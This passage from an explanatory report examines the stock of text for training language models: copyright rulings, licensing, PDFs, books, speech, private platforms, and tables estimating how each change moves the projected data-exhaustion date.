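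The first American appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had trained a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of legal points). On September 29, 2026, the court held that headnotes were protected by copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, puts the number of protected headnotes at 2,243.

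Mills takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. If other courts agreed, publishers could take text out of the free stock by offering to license it. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, so its effect on language models is uncertain. Ross had also built a direct competitor to Westlaw, which Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as a legal search tool, and most web pages do not face such direct competition.

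Technical blocks may gain legal force in the United States too. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, claiming, among other things, that it had circumvented technical protections.

### New sources of text

Developers have only recently begun to use PDFs, a large source of text, because columns, tables and scanned pages make the text hard to extract. The Olmo 3 developers recovered about 970 billion tokens from scientific PDFs. FinePDFs, a public dataset that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025, has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents.

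Books are a smaller source of text than many people assume. Harvard Library's Institutional Books dataset has 242 billion tokens from about 983,000 scanned volumes that are out of copyright. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different books worldwide. These would contain 16 trillion tokens at 125,000 tokens each, or 32 trillion if they were as long as the Harvard volumes. Many are still in copyright or have never been scanned.

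Transcribed speech adds little text per hour of recording. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 11,000 tokens. A developer would need to transcribe 90 million hours to get a trillion tokens, and much of the result would be small talk or repetition. Epoch AI's much larger estimate for video also counts the pictures.

Publishers rarely say how many tokens they license. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day of 800 words each produces about 73 million tokens a year. A fifty-year archive would contain less than 4 billion tokens, so a developer would need more than 270 such archives to get a trillion. Licenses are therefore mainly a way to get recent, reliable text and avoid lawsuits.

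Licensing agreements can also shut out competitors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers but barred those of other companies, a pattern the researchers attribute to such agreements.

Most text is on private platforms. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about the same amount. When they added both to a high estimate for the indexed web, also about a quadrillion tokens, the projected exhaustion date was only about a year and a half later.

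The runway formula gives a similar answer. Tripling the stock delays the date by 1.3 years. Adding the two quadrillion to the median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web would multiply the stock by almost five and delay the date by 1.8 years. Pablo Villalobos later told Nature that private text probably totaled one quadrillion tokens, which would still delay the date by 1.2 years.

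Villalobos and colleagues doubt that any developer will use all this text. Training on private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training material than web pages. Competing companies own the platforms, so no single training run is likely to include text from all of them. However, Nature reported in 2024 that several social media firms said they trained models on some of their own material.

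### Gains and losses compared

The table converts each change into a shift in the exhaustion date. It assumes 100 trillion tokens of good public text, as in the earlier example of the effective stock, and datasets that grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. Repetition doesn't affect these shifts, because developers can repeat old and new text equally.

| Change | Size | Shift in exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|
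| **Losses** | | |
| Developers lose all the text restricted by April 2024 | 5–7% of the stock | 3–4 weeks earlier |
| The whole stock becomes as restricted as the largest sites | 20–33% | 3–5 months earlier |
| Courts enforce every restriction in terms of service | 45–55% | 8–11 months earlier |
| **Gains** | | |
| Licenses for 100 newspaper archives | 0.4 trillion tokens | 1–2 days later |
| 90 million hours of transcribed speech | 1 trillion | 4 days later |
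| PDFs in FinePDFs | 3 trillion | 12 days later |
| Every book in the world | 16–32 trillion | 2–4 months later |
| Closed platforms and messages | 2,000 trillion before filtering | about 1.5 years later |

The losses assume that developers comply fully and discard their old copies, so they are upper limits for companies that already have the text. Even losing half the stock would be a smaller change than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's original estimate. The easiest gains for developers are smaller still, although a few billion tokens of good writing on a particular subject can be more useful than the table suggests.

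### Why there is no single stock

Adding up the world's text suggests that every developer draws on the same supply. In practice, a search company may have years of old crawls and a video platform, while a newcomer may have only Common Crawl. Three imaginary developers show how much this matters, in trillions of tokens of good text:

| Developer | Public web | Licensed or private | Total | Date compared with a stock of 100 trillion |
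|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | 95 | 50 | 145 | 5 months later |
| AI company with licenses | 75 | 5 | 80 | 3 months earlier |
| Newcomer using only Common Crawl | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1.6 years earlier |

The same restriction can also widen these differences. Site owners who depend on search traffic hesitate to block a crawler that serves both search and training. Lee and Becker argue that this gives established search companies an unfair advantage and tempts newcomers to evade blocks. A newcomer that complies may run short of text long before the date estimated from the world total, while its competitors still have plenty.
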